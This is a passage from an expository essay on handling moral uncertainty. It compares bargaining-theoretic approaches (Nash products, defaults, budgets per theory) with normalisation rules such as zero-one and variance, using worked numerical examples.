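The rat research is worse than cash according to both theories, so Abdullah would never fund it. Yet its presence among the applications changes his choice from disease eradication to cash. Replacing cash with disease eradication raises the gain for animals and humans together from 60 to 65 when gains are measured from −50, which is a small proportional change, but from 0 to 5 when they are measured from 10.

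Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think such an application should make no difference. They propose looking for each theory's worst result only among options that aren't worse than some alternative according to every theory. They point out that expected choiceworthiness has the same problem if we set the units by the spread of the available options, and that the same remedy works there, so they don't count this as an advantage for either approach.

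Using doing nothing as the default can settle a decision in advance, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two people unless you push a man in front of it. One theory recommends pushing him and the other forbids it. According to the theory that forbids it, any chance of pushing him is worse than the default. The delegates must therefore choose to do nothing, even if you have a credence of 0.99 in the theory that recommends pushing.

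### How a theory with 1% credence can win

When there are only two options, we can calculate how the default affects the result. Let theory A's favourite be worth (1, 0) and theory B's favourite (0, 1), and let the default be worth *d*_A and *d*_B. The delegates choose a lottery in which A's favourite has the probability

*p*_A(1 − *d*_B) + *p*_B*d*_A

If this number is above 1, they choose A's favourite for certain, and if it is below 0, they choose B's.

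With each theory's worst result as the default, *d*_A and *d*_B are both 0 and the probability equals the credence in A. The random dictator point gives the same answer, because with only two options no lottery is better than that default for both theories. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, applies this to someone with a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable to abstaining, and 0.1 that it is seriously wrong. The delegates recommend a lottery with a 90% chance of eating meat, however serious the wrong would be. Someone who maximised expected choiceworthiness would probably abstain.

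Other defaults can reverse the balance of power. Suppose the credence in A is 0.99 and the credence in B is 0.01.

| Default for A and B | Chance of A's favourite | Chance of B's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 99% | 1% |
| −40, −0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| −100, −0.5 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| −200, −0.5 | 0% | 100% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for B's favourite, *y*, to win outright against A's favourite, *x*:

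*p*_B/*p*_A > [*u*_A(*x*) − *u*_A(*y*)]/[*u*_A(*y*) − *u*_A(*d*)] × [*u*_B(*y*) − *u*_B(*d*)]/[*u*_B(*y*) − *u*_B(*x*)]

The left side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. With the default at (−200, −0.5), the right side is 1/200 × 1.5/1 = 0.0075, so the delegates choose B. With the default at (−100, −0.5), the right side is 0.015, so they choose the mixture.

This happens because the formula responds to proportional changes in each theory's gain. When the default is 200 points below zero for A, replacing A's favourite with B's lowers A's gain from 201 to 200, or about 0.5%. The same change triples B's gain, from 0.5 to 1.5, which outweighs A's small loss even though A has 99 times B's credence.

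A default like this is plausible. Suppose the decision is about how to spend £20 and the default is extinction. According to theory A, the gap between extinction and the two options may be hundreds of times larger than the gap between the options themselves, while according to B, extinction may be only slightly worse than either option. The decision would then follow B because extinction is so bad according to A, even though Alice is almost certain that A is true.

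This matters because people hope that bargaining will prevent fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so if Heiyau maximises expected choiceworthiness, she may end up devoting nearly all her time and money to helping them.

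Under the Nash product, multiplying the value of helping insects by a billion changes nothing, so the number of insects can't determine her decision in this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore consider the approach somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, though the condition above shows that it isn't immune. They leave open whether we should want immunity. Someone almost certain of consequentialism might still be right to refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because they have a small credence that killing is gravely wrong. They also cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that avoiding fanaticism requires a kind of timidity, in which even an arbitrarily large increase in a possible payoff can't make up for an arbitrarily small drop in its probability.

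### One decision or two?

In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people nearby. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table gives the value of each combination of choices, first under total utilitarianism and then under common-sense morality.

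| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under utilitarianism, the donation matters 19 times as much as the choice about killing, and under common-sense morality the reverse is true. If the delegates consider both decisions together and measure gains from each theory's worst result, they let two people die and reduce extinction risk, following each theory on the decision that matters more under it.

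If the delegates consider the decisions one at a time, each decision has only two options and they toss a coin for it. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the average value is 0 for each theory instead of 9. The delegates can't trade concessions between decisions considered separately.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and regard it as a serious defect, because nobody can plan a whole life as one decision and they see no principled way to choose anything smaller. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem if the units stay fixed and the theories agree that the two issues are independent. Jenny gets the same answer whether she adds up the values for both decisions at once or for each separately.

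Gustafsson's paper raises a related difficulty about decisions made at different times. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.5 in each of theories A and B, and a new argument will soon raise one of them to 0.6. If it supports A, she will choose between Up, worth (5, 1), and Down, worth (4, 4). If it supports B, Down will still be worth (4, 4), but Up will be worth (1, 5). If she always follows her favourite theory, she will choose Up in both cases.

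But the chance that the argument supports A, given that A is true, is only 0.6. Alice's plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 if A is true, and by symmetry 3.4 if B is true. Choosing Down both times would have been worth 4 whichever theory is true. Gustafsson concludes that we should reject the rule of following one's favourite theory, and extends the argument to several other rules that avoid comparing units between theories.

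The Nash product with each theory's worst result as the default has the same problem. After the news, the delegates choose Up with probability 0.6, and the whole plan is worth 3.64 according to each theory, still less than 4. If the delegates bargained over the whole plan before the news, they would agree to choose Down both times.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) defends a bargaining approach and answers the problem of small worlds by proposing that Jenny's options are the plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so the delegates should consider both decisions together. But nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the rule doesn't require one.

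This works for Jenny, but it is less clear that it works for Alice, who can plan to choose Down and then reconsider after the news. If her delegates bargain again at that point, she loses the advantage of the plan. To keep it, she would need a reason to stick to an agreement they made when her credences were different.

### Compromises and coin tosses

Another attraction of bargaining is that it can recommend splitting a donation. James has a fixed budget and is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare deserves it. On each theory, an extra pound to a cause is worth the same however much James has already given to it. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he should give everything to one cause, unless the two are tied. Many people would rather split the money. If the default is each theory's worst result and James has a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours poverty, maximising the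 Nash product gives a 60–40 split.

But the formula gives the same score to the split and to a lottery with a 60% chance that all the money goes to poverty and a 40% chance that it all goes to animal welfare. The two have the same average value under each theory, and the formula uses only these averages. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. If they aren't, the formula doesn't explain why splitting appeals to them.

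The Nash product penalizes differences in an option's expected value between moral theories, but not uncertainty about facts. Suppose one option is equally likely to be worth (2, 1) or (1, 2) under two theories, while another is certain to be worth (2, 1). If the units are comparable and the credences equal, both have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. Measured from (0, 0), the Nash product with credences as exponents is 1.5 for the uncertain option and about 1.41 for the certain one. The uncertain option scores higher because its average value is the same under both theories. Greaves adds that people are just as inclined to spread their donations when they are unsure about facts, such as which charity is more effective, and the Nash product gives them no reason to do so in that case.

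The rule can also violate independence by preferring a lottery to both of its prizes, which was Peitler's objection to the Nash solution for people. Switching to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution may not help. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which is also about people, proves that no rule for combining preferences can satisfy the paper's rationality condition and agree with either solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the violation as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from expected choiceworthiness must break some axiom of expected utility theory.

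A theory that ranks all options equally causes a different problem, which Greaves raises at the end of her slides. It gains nothing from any option, so its factor in the product is always zero and every option scores zero. Even a tiny credence that nothing matters would leave the delegates with almost nothing to recommend. Ignoring theories with nothing to gain would avoid this, but a theory that ranked one option a millionth of a point above another would still count in full. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem because an indifferent theory adds the same amount to every option's total, which doesn't affect their ranking.

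In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Their main reasons were the problem of small worlds and the attitude to risk, and they thought worries about fanaticism were the best reason to disagree. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), leaves open which of the two is better.

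### Giving each theory a budget

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a default that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt didn't consider. Each theory's delegate owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and by default spends it as the theory recommends. The delegates make a deal only if both gain from it, and the ordinary Nash solution, without exponents, determines which deal they make. Credences therefore affect the result only through the default. Plant proposed an earlier version in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), and Lloyd develops a similar idea that includes contracts about future choices in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*.

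Suppose Jane wants to give away her fortune and has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 0.4 in one that favours local soup kitchens. The delegates have nothing to trade, so 60% of the money goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this intuitive and note that some large donors already divide their giving in roughly this way.

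In another case, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which favours a contraception charity. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions she gives to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the values are

Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*

Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

With equal credences, the default gives half the money to each theory's favourite charity. The two donations cancel out, so the default is worth 0 according to both theories. Giving everything to malaria nets is worth 3 according to both, so the delegates agree to do that instead.

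The choice of default matters much more when the credences are unequal. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.8 in total utilitarianism. The default is then worth 6 to the utilitarian delegate, who won't accept a deal worth 3. The delegates agree to give about 56% to fertility and 44% to malaria nets. If we instead use Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula with no donation as the default, about 10% goes to fertility and 90% to nets. Both methods use the same credences and values, but the default is worth much more to the utilitarian delegate in the first.

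When a choice can't be divided, each delegate gets a lottery ticket instead of a budget. Suppose ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and a flood is coming. On Peter Singer's view in this example, every animal's life has the same weight, while on Shelly Kagan's, a canary's life has a quarter of the weight of a giraffe's.

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
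| Save all the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save all the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Save six giraffes and twelve canaries | 16 | 8 |
| Default: toss a coin between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Saving some of each species is better for both delegates than tossing the coin, so they agree to it, without comparing figures across the two views. If we treated the figures in the table as comparable and gave both views equal credence, expected choiceworthiness would favour saving all the canaries, by an average of 12.5 to 12.

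When the delegates can't find a deal, the lottery determines what you do. If you have a credence of 0.1 in the theory that recommends pushing the man in front of the trolley, you push him with a probability of 10%. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about this result. One finds it plausible and another "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer an alternative, in which you do whatever the lottery would most probably have selected. That avoids the randomness, but in a choice between two options with no possible deal, it means following the theory in which you have more credence, however little is at stake according to that theory.

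A theory's share rests on the idea that each theory is entitled to control resources in proportion to its credence. Someone who rejects this idea, perhaps because they think a theory with higher stakes should get more, has no reason to accept the default. Like the random dictator point, the share doesn't describe what would happen without an agreement.

When different people hold the moral theories, the default can be what would actually happen if they failed to agree. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) argues for giving everyone a say in the long-term future, partly because everyone's moral theories would then have seats in a real moral parliament. The parties in such a parliament would have a factual default, but they could try to influence it in advance, and they would face the problems of threats and unequal power that come with it.

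### The line between permissible and forbidden

Many moral theories divide actions into permissible and forbidden ones, which might give choiceworthiness a zero that we don't have to choose. MacAskill and colleagues allow that a theory could have a non-arbitrary zero, in which case one option could be twice as choiceworthy as another.

For most of their book, however, they call an option permissible only if no available option is more choiceworthy. If we set zero at this threshold, the best available option always scores zero and every worse option is negative. The threshold also moves when the options change. On a demanding theory, dinner at the restaurant may be permissible if Alice can't help anyone with her £20, but forbidden once she can buy bed nets. This zero therefore can't mean the same thing in two decisions with different options.

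Theories that permit less than the best have a more stable line. Common-sense morality, for example, may permit Alice to keep most of her income whether or not she could do more good by giving it away. But one such theory might require her to give 5% of her income and another 50%. If we set both lines to zero, we treat giving 5% under the first theory as equal in value to giving 50% under the second. The two amounts have the same moral status, but the reasons for giving them may not be equally strong. Even if they were, we wouldn't know how much worse it is to fall short by one theory's standards than by the other's.

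Some moral theories draw no line between permitted and forbidden acts. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast absolutist deontology, which recognises only permissions and prohibitions, with scalar utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes as better or worse and forbids nothing. Assigning scalar utilitarianism a zero would add something its defenders deliberately left out.

Even if the theories shared a line of permissibility, setting zero there wouldn't change how expected choiceworthiness ranks the options, because moving a theory's zero changes every option's expected value by the same amount. It would matter to a rule that counted only wrongdoing. Suppose the theories' units are comparable and zero marks the line of permissibility. Alice has a credence of 0.9 in theory A, which gives two options 3 and 1, and 0.1 in theory B, which gives them −5 and 0. The expected choiceworthiness is 2.2 for the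 first option and 0.9 for the second. If Alice wants only to minimise expected wrongdoing, she ignores the positive figures and chooses the second option, which neither theory forbids.

Now suppose that A is stricter and its line is 2 points higher, so its figures become 1 and −1. The first option still leads by 1.3 in expected choiceworthiness. But the second option's expected wrongdoing is now 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the first, so Alice switches to the first. This rule depends on where the line is, but it also needs a common unit to weigh one theory's wrongs against the other's.

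The line of permissibility also makes a poor default for bargaining. In both of Jane's donation decisions, each theory forbids giving to any charity but the one it ranks best. If the delegates measured their gains from that line, no use of the money would be acceptable to both. They would have to reject the malaria nets because both theories count giving to them as wrong, although both rank the nets above splitting the money equally between fertility and contraception.

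## Can scales be matched by range or spread instead?

Even a shared line between permitted and forbidden acts would not determine the units of utility. Some rules set the units without a shared default, by rescaling each value system's utilities so that they vary by the same amount across the options.

### The zero-one rule

The simplest measure of variation is the range, the distance from the worst option to the best. The zero-one rule sets every value system's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. For the agreements X = (10, 2), Y = (7, 5) and Z = (3, 10), party A's range is 7 and party B's is 8. X becomes (1, 0), Y becomes (0.57, 0.38) and Z becomes (0, 1). X and Z tie with a total of 1 because the rule counts each of A's points as 8/7 of one of B's, so the 7 points A loses in moving from X to Z equal the 8 points B gains.

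Economists call the sum of these rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from weaker versions of Arrow's conditions. Arrow required the social ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. But to judge from preferences alone whether A prefers X to Y more strongly than B prefers Y to X, we must look at how each of them compares X and Y with other options. Dhillon and Mertens therefore drop the part of Arrow's condition that makes society ignore the strength of preferences.

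In its place, they require society to ignore redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is equally good in everyone's view. Suppose A and B both thought Y as good as an even chance of X or Z, and later both came to think it as good as a 3/4 chance of X and a 1/4 chance of Z. Under this condition, the change shouldn't affect how society ranks X, Z and the lotteries between them. The zero-one rule meets the condition because a lottery is never better than its best prize or worse than its worst, so a redundant option can't extend anyone's range.

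Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation, which starts from Harsanyi's theorem. If society respects unanimous preferences, its utility is a weighted sum of everyone's zero-one utilities, but the weights can depend on what everyone prefers. Society could give extra weight to people with unusual preferences, to protect minorities, or very little weight to people it thinks have bad taste. Three more conditions rule this out:

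- The rate of exchange between two people depends only on their own preferences. This stops society from giving someone more weight for being in a minority.
- Changes in preferences about redundant options leave the rates alone. With the previous condition, this makes each person's weight constant, so bad taste no longer costs anyone influence.
- Society treats everyone alike, so all the weights are equal.

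The proof requires at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and some restrictions on preferences, such as that no two people have identical ones. Börgers and Choo present the conditions as a way to recognise a relative utilitarian planner from the planner's choices, and take no position on whether a planner ought to satisfy them. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends the approach to people who disagree about probabilities. Society then averages their beliefs and adds their zero-one utilities.

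*Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal 2000) supports a similar rule with a different argument. In its model, people's preferences stay fixed, while the goods they have to share vary. They agree that giving all the goods to one person would be equally bad whoever that person was. Under Segal's axioms, the best policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each person's weight is 1 divided by the most utility they could get from the goods. If all the goods would be worth 60 to Ann and 20 to Bob, each of Bob's points counts three times as much as each of Ann's. But the 60 has to be measured from a zero, presumably Ann's utility if she receives nothing. Segal's rule therefore uses a default, and Pivato's argument for measuring gains from the default to the best outcome is a variant of Segal's.

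The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the zero-one rule for moral theories in 2000, as the "principle of equity among moral theories". In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories have equal credence. The first assigns three options values of 10, 9 and 0, and the second assigns them 0, 90 and 100. Without rescaling, the third option has the highest average, 50, just ahead of the second with 49.5. Lockhart's principle shrinks the second theory's values to 0, 9 and 10. The second option then wins with an average of 9, against 5 for each of the others, which seems right because both theories value it almost as highly as their top option. Lockhart compares the principle to an election, which counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel.

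### Why the best and the worst?

Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1 over all the options. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, makes the same charge of arbitrariness against Lockhart, asking why we should equalise the distance between the best and worst options rather than between the best and the average.

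The choice among these alternatives can change which agreement wins. For the three agreements, the distance from the average to the best is 3.33 for A and 4.33 for B. If we make these distances equal, each of A's points counts as 1.3 of B's, and X wins. The distance from the worst to the average is 3.67 for both, so if we make those distances equal instead, A's points and B's points count the same, and Z wins. Sen's suggestion amounts to this second method when everyone faces the same number of options.

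The zero-one rule also cannot be applied to a theory that has no best or worst option. According to total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always makes a world better, and adding another miserable one always makes it worse. If the options include worlds of every size, the theory has no finite range to set equal to 1.

### Six rules and four kinds of theory

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, think one can answer the charge of arbitrariness by considering the purpose of the rules. They propose a principle of "equal say", under which moral theories that a person gives equal credence should have equal influence over that person's decisions. (Whether theories deserve equal influence is a separate question.) They compare the three rules above with three new ones, which equalise the variance,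 the average distance from the median option, or the average difference between two options. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Equalising it also equalises the standard deviation, which is its square root.

They test the rules on four kinds of theory. A Bipolar theory divides options into two groups, with little difference in value within each. An example is a theory that evaluates acts only by whether they violate rights. An Outlier theory puts most options close together, with a few far above and a few far below. A Top-Heavy theory puts nearly all options near the top and a few far below, and a Bottom-Heavy theory is the reverse.

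A numerical version shows how much the rules disagree. Suppose there are 100 options, and each theory starts with a scale from 0 to 1. Bipolar puts 50 options at 1 and 50 at 0. Outlier puts one at 1, one at 0 and 98 in the middle. Top-Heavy puts 99 at 1 and one at 0, and Bottom-Heavy does the opposite. The table gives the length of each theory's scale after rescaling, relative to Bipolar's. A longer scale gives a theory more influence.

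| What the rule makes equal | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (zero-one) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Average minus worst | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Variance | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Average distance from the median | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average difference between two options | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy are mirror images, so it is hard to see why one should have about a hundred times the influence of the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the second and third rules for this reason.

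Their objection to the zero-one rule is that it gives Bipolar theories too much influence. In one example, Sophie has a credence of 0.99 in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The zero-one rule makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom, so she must tell the truth, and this would be so even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

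The three new rules lengthen the Outlier scale relative to the Bipolar one, which is the right direction for Sophie, but the factor in the table ranges from 7 to 50. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no clear intuition about which of the three rules is right.

None of these factors is nearly large enough to make lying the right choice for Sophie. If her family has four members, saving them moves her about one five-billionth of the way along the utilitarian scale. Utilitarianism's scale would have to be about 50 million times as long as absolutism's before she should lie. Suppose half of all options involve lying, and utilitarianism puts every option in the middle of its scale except for a few at the two extremes. Under the variance rule, Sophie should then lie only if the extreme options together make up less than about four parts in ten million billion of the total. That may be true, since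 hardly anyone ever gets the chance to affect ten billion lives. But the variance rule then gives the intended answer only if we have a way to weight options, and the answer depends mostly on those weights.

### Two ways to measure equal say

Because examples can't settle the matter, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define equal say formally in two ways. A theory that ranks all options equally has no influence, so the first definition measures a theory's say by its distance from the nearest such theory.

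For the three agreements, we can treat A's utilities as the point (10, 7, 3) in three-dimensional space. The uniform points are those with three equal coordinates, and the nearest one depends on how we measure distance:

| How we measure distance | Nearest uniform point | A's distance | B's distance | Rule that makes the distances equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The mean, 6.67 | 4.97 | 5.72 | Variance |
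| Sum of the gaps | The median, 7 | 7 | 8 | Average distance from the median |
| Largest single gap | Halfway between best and worst, 6.5 | 3.5 | 4 | Zero-one |

The straight-line distance is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options, so equalizing the distances also equalizes the variances. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this measure the most natural because it is the only one of its family that treats all directions in the space alike. They admit that it is not obviously correct, and that there are infinitely many other measures between the ones in the table. So the argument excludes the two rules that treat mirror images differently, but it does not exclude the zero-one rule.

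Their second definition comes from the study of elections, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the result. Suppose someone adds a tiny amount of credence to theory A, knowing nothing about how her other credences are divided. This changes her choice between two options only if they were almost tied beforehand. The larger the difference in value between the options according to A, the larger the gap the extra credence can close, so the chance of changing her choice is proportional to that difference. Giving every theory the same chance therefore means scaling the theories so that the average difference in value between two options is the same for each.

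But some choices matter more than others within a single theory. Under utilitarianism, preventing a million deaths matters much more than preventing a pinprick. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply the chance of changing the choice by the improvement it would bring. That improvement is again the difference in value between the two options, so the product is the squared difference. Its average over all pairs of options is always proportional to the variance.

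We can check this with the agreements. A's differences are 3, 4 and 7, and their squares add to 74. B's are 3, 5 and 8, and their squares add to 98. To make the two totals equal, each of A's points must count as √(98/74), or about 1.15, of B's, the same rate we get by equalising the variances directly.

The improvement has to be measured in some unit, and the choice of unit assumes part of what we might have hoped the proof would show. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure the improvement on the normalised scale, and require only that the same scale is used to choose options and to measure each theory's power. The variance rule is the only rule that gives every theory equal power when power is measured on the rule's own scale. Someone with independent evidence that a theory has higher stakes would have no reason to accept that scale.

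Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support, and because they think it follows from the most natural version of each. Their case is reasonable if we already want equal say. But someone who prefers a different measure of distance, or cares only about the chance of changing a decision, gets a different rule from the same premises.

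### One decision or all possible decisions

Lockhart's principle rescales theories for each decision, using only the options available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a narrow method. They prefer a broad one, which equalises the average variance over all sets of options a person might face, weighted by how likely each set is.

Their main reason is that narrow methods give every theory the same stakes in every decision. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little to utilitarians and a great deal to Kantians, but a narrow method can't represent this. Narrow methods can also lead a person in circles. Suppose she has a credence of 0.4 in theory R and 0.3 in each of S and T, and the theories value options J, K and L as follows:

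| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow rule of this kind gives each theory's preferred option the same lead over the other. The size of the difference drops out, and the option favoured by more than half of her credence wins:

- Between J and K, theories R and T favour K, so K wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
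- Between K and L, theories R and S favour L, so L wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between L and J, theories S and T favour J, so J wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

She would choose K over J, L over K and J over L. If she kept the units in the table for every decision, L would score 1.1, K 1.0 and J 0.9, so she would choose L over both K and J.

Hardly anyone could use a broad method. Sophie would have to know roughly where each theory places lying to a murderer among all the options she might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they want to know which choice is correct, which is a separate question from what procedure people should follow.

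In *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year and with two of the same authors, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reach the opposite conclusion. They prefer the narrow version partly because people can apply it. They are also less troubled by the point about stakes, because they use the rule only for theories that can't be compared. If there is no fact about how R's scale relates to S's, a decision can't have higher stakes for R than for S. They accept that, under the narrow version, removing an option nobody would choose can change which remaining option is best, and they say it would be reasonable to consider this a decisive objection.

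### Armstrong's comparison

Armstrong, who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, draws a different lesson from their joint work. He writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that they found no rule better than the others in every way. He applies the rules to complete policies, which specify what to do in every situation, and compares the policies' expected utilities. The table lists the properties on which the rules differ.

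| What the rule makes equal | Treats mirror images alike | Ignores duplicate options | Ignores irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (zero-one) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus average | No | No | Yes |
| Average minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Average difference between two options | Yes | No | No |

Under all five rules, a theory's advocate can gain by lying about the theory's values, and adding a third option can change the ranking of the other two.

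Duplicating an option can change which of the three agreements wins. If we equalise the variances, X wins with 4.09, just ahead of Z with 4.08. Now suppose the parties can sign X in blue or black ink, and we count these as two options. A's standard deviation hardly changes, but B's falls from 3.30 to 3.27, so B's points count for slightly more. Z now wins by 4.10 to 4.09, only because we counted X twice.

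MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem by giving each option a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If X has a weight of 1/3, its blue and black versions share that weight, so the variance stays the same. Weights also help with theories that have no best or worst option. If options worth 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the variance is 2, although the values have no upper limit. This works only if the weights shrink fast enough. With the same weights on options worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, even the average is infinite.

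The last column of the table worries Armstrong more. Suppose a person has an even chance of facing a decision that matters only under theory A, and will otherwise face one that matters only under theory B. Each decision is between a choice worth 1 and a choice worth 0. The expected utility of her policy has a standard deviation of 0.25 under both theories. Now suppose that just before B's decision she will notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, so her policy can specify a different choice for each colour. If we count all policies equally, B's standard deviation falls to about 0.18, because half of the policies choose well under one colour and badly under the other, which puts their scores between the extremes. A's standard deviation is still 0.25, so matching the two makes B's points count about 1.4 times as much as A's, although the star's colour is irrelevant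 to both theories. The range is 0.5 for both theories with or without the star.

This is a good objection to equalising variance over policies, but the broad method of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoids it in this example. They calculate the variance for each decision and then average the results, so dividing B's decision into two equally likely versions leaves B's average variance unchanged.

Armstrong is most attracted to equalising the distance between the average and the best, because an agent's job is to do better than acting at random. He sees less reason to care about the worst policy, which nobody would follow, but acknowledges that the zero-one rule has the best formal properties.

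### How a default can return

None of these rules requires the parties to name a default, but each requires them to choose which options to include when measuring the variation, and those options can include a failed outcome. The table shows the rate under each rule, meaning how many of B's points count as much as one of A's, first for the three agreements alone, then with total failure at (0, 0) added, and then with the status quo at (6, 0) added instead. X wins if the rate is above 8/7 (about 1.143), and Z wins if it is below.

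| What the rule makes equal | Agreements only | With total failure | With the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (zero-one) | 1.14, tie | 1.00, Z | 1.43, X |
| Best minus average | 1.30, X | 1.15, X | 1.64, X |
| Average minus worst | 1.00, Z | 0.85, Z | 1.21, X |
| Variance | 1.15, X | 0.99, Z | 1.51, X |
| Average distance from the median | 1.14, tie | 0.93, Z | 1.63, X |
| Average difference between two options | 1.14, tie | 0.97, Z | 1.50, X |

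Under the variance rule, adding total failure turns X's narrow lead into a clear win for Z, by 3.44 to 3.16, although nobody would choose failure. Failure is 3 points worse than A's worst agreement but only 2 points worse than B's, so it widens A's spread more and makes each of A's points count for less. The status quo lies within A's range but below B's, so it has the opposite effect. In this example, the result depends more on which outcomes are in the set than on which rule we use. Five of the six rules favour Z when the set includes failure, and all six favour X when it includes the status quo.

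The zero-one rule can reintroduce a default. If the set of outcomes includes a failure that every party considers the worst, the rule assigns 0 to that failure and 1 to each party's best outcome, which is the same as the default-to-best scale with failure as the default. Someone who applies the rule to "all possible outcomes" and includes everyone's death may therefore have chosen a default without noticing.

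Weighting the options makes this less abrupt under the variance rule but doesn't remove the problem. If the three agreements have equal weights, a weight of about 0.6% on total failure is enough to change the choice from X to Z. The threshold is so low because X and Z start almost tied, but in a close decision we would still need a reason for choosing 0.5% instead of 1%.

### What could justify the weights?

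Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting options by a person's prior credences, meaning how likely she would have thought each option before she had any evidence. If the weights came from her current credences, the exchange rate between her moral theories would change as she learned more. She might then choose something knowing that she would regret it once she had chosen it.

Prior credences avoid this, but it is unclear why they should have moral authority. If there are objectively correct priors, they could give everyone the same exchange rates. On a subjective view, a person's prior is just a psychological fact about her. Two people with the same information and the same credences in utilitarianism and Kantianism might then have to act differently because one initially thought it more likely that she would face choices about lying. When the parties are people, they would also need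 to agree on one prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that anyone who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs already has this problem.

We could instead include only outcomes the decision-maker can actually bring about. Failure would then count in a negotiation, because either party can cause it by walking out, but extinction would not count in Alice's decision about how to spend £20. This rule is principled, but it gives power to whoever decides which options are available. In the example, A would like to exclude total failure and B would like to include it.

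A reader of Armstrong's post proposed instead assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same under every theory. The comparison would then rest on realistic choices rather than remote catastrophes. But a theory under which money hardly matters would get enormous weight, so the reader suggested using a small share of everything a person owns. The reader then noticed a worse problem. If spending on a theory has diminishing returns, spending less on it makes an extra dollar more valuable under that theory. To keep the value of a dollar equal, we must then give the theory less weight, which makes us spend even less on it, until we spend nothing on it.

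*Best utility normalisation method to date?* (Armstrong, 2019) abandons averaging over all policies. Acting at random could mean typing random letters or picking randomly from a list of outcomes, and these give different averages. If one choice leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is also unclear whether to count twenty-one options or two. Armstrong instead uses the random dictator point, the lottery over the theories' favourites that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered as a default for bargaining. He scales each theory's utilities so that its best outcome is 1 unit above this point. Duplicate options then no longer matter, and policies that every theory considers terrible have no influence.

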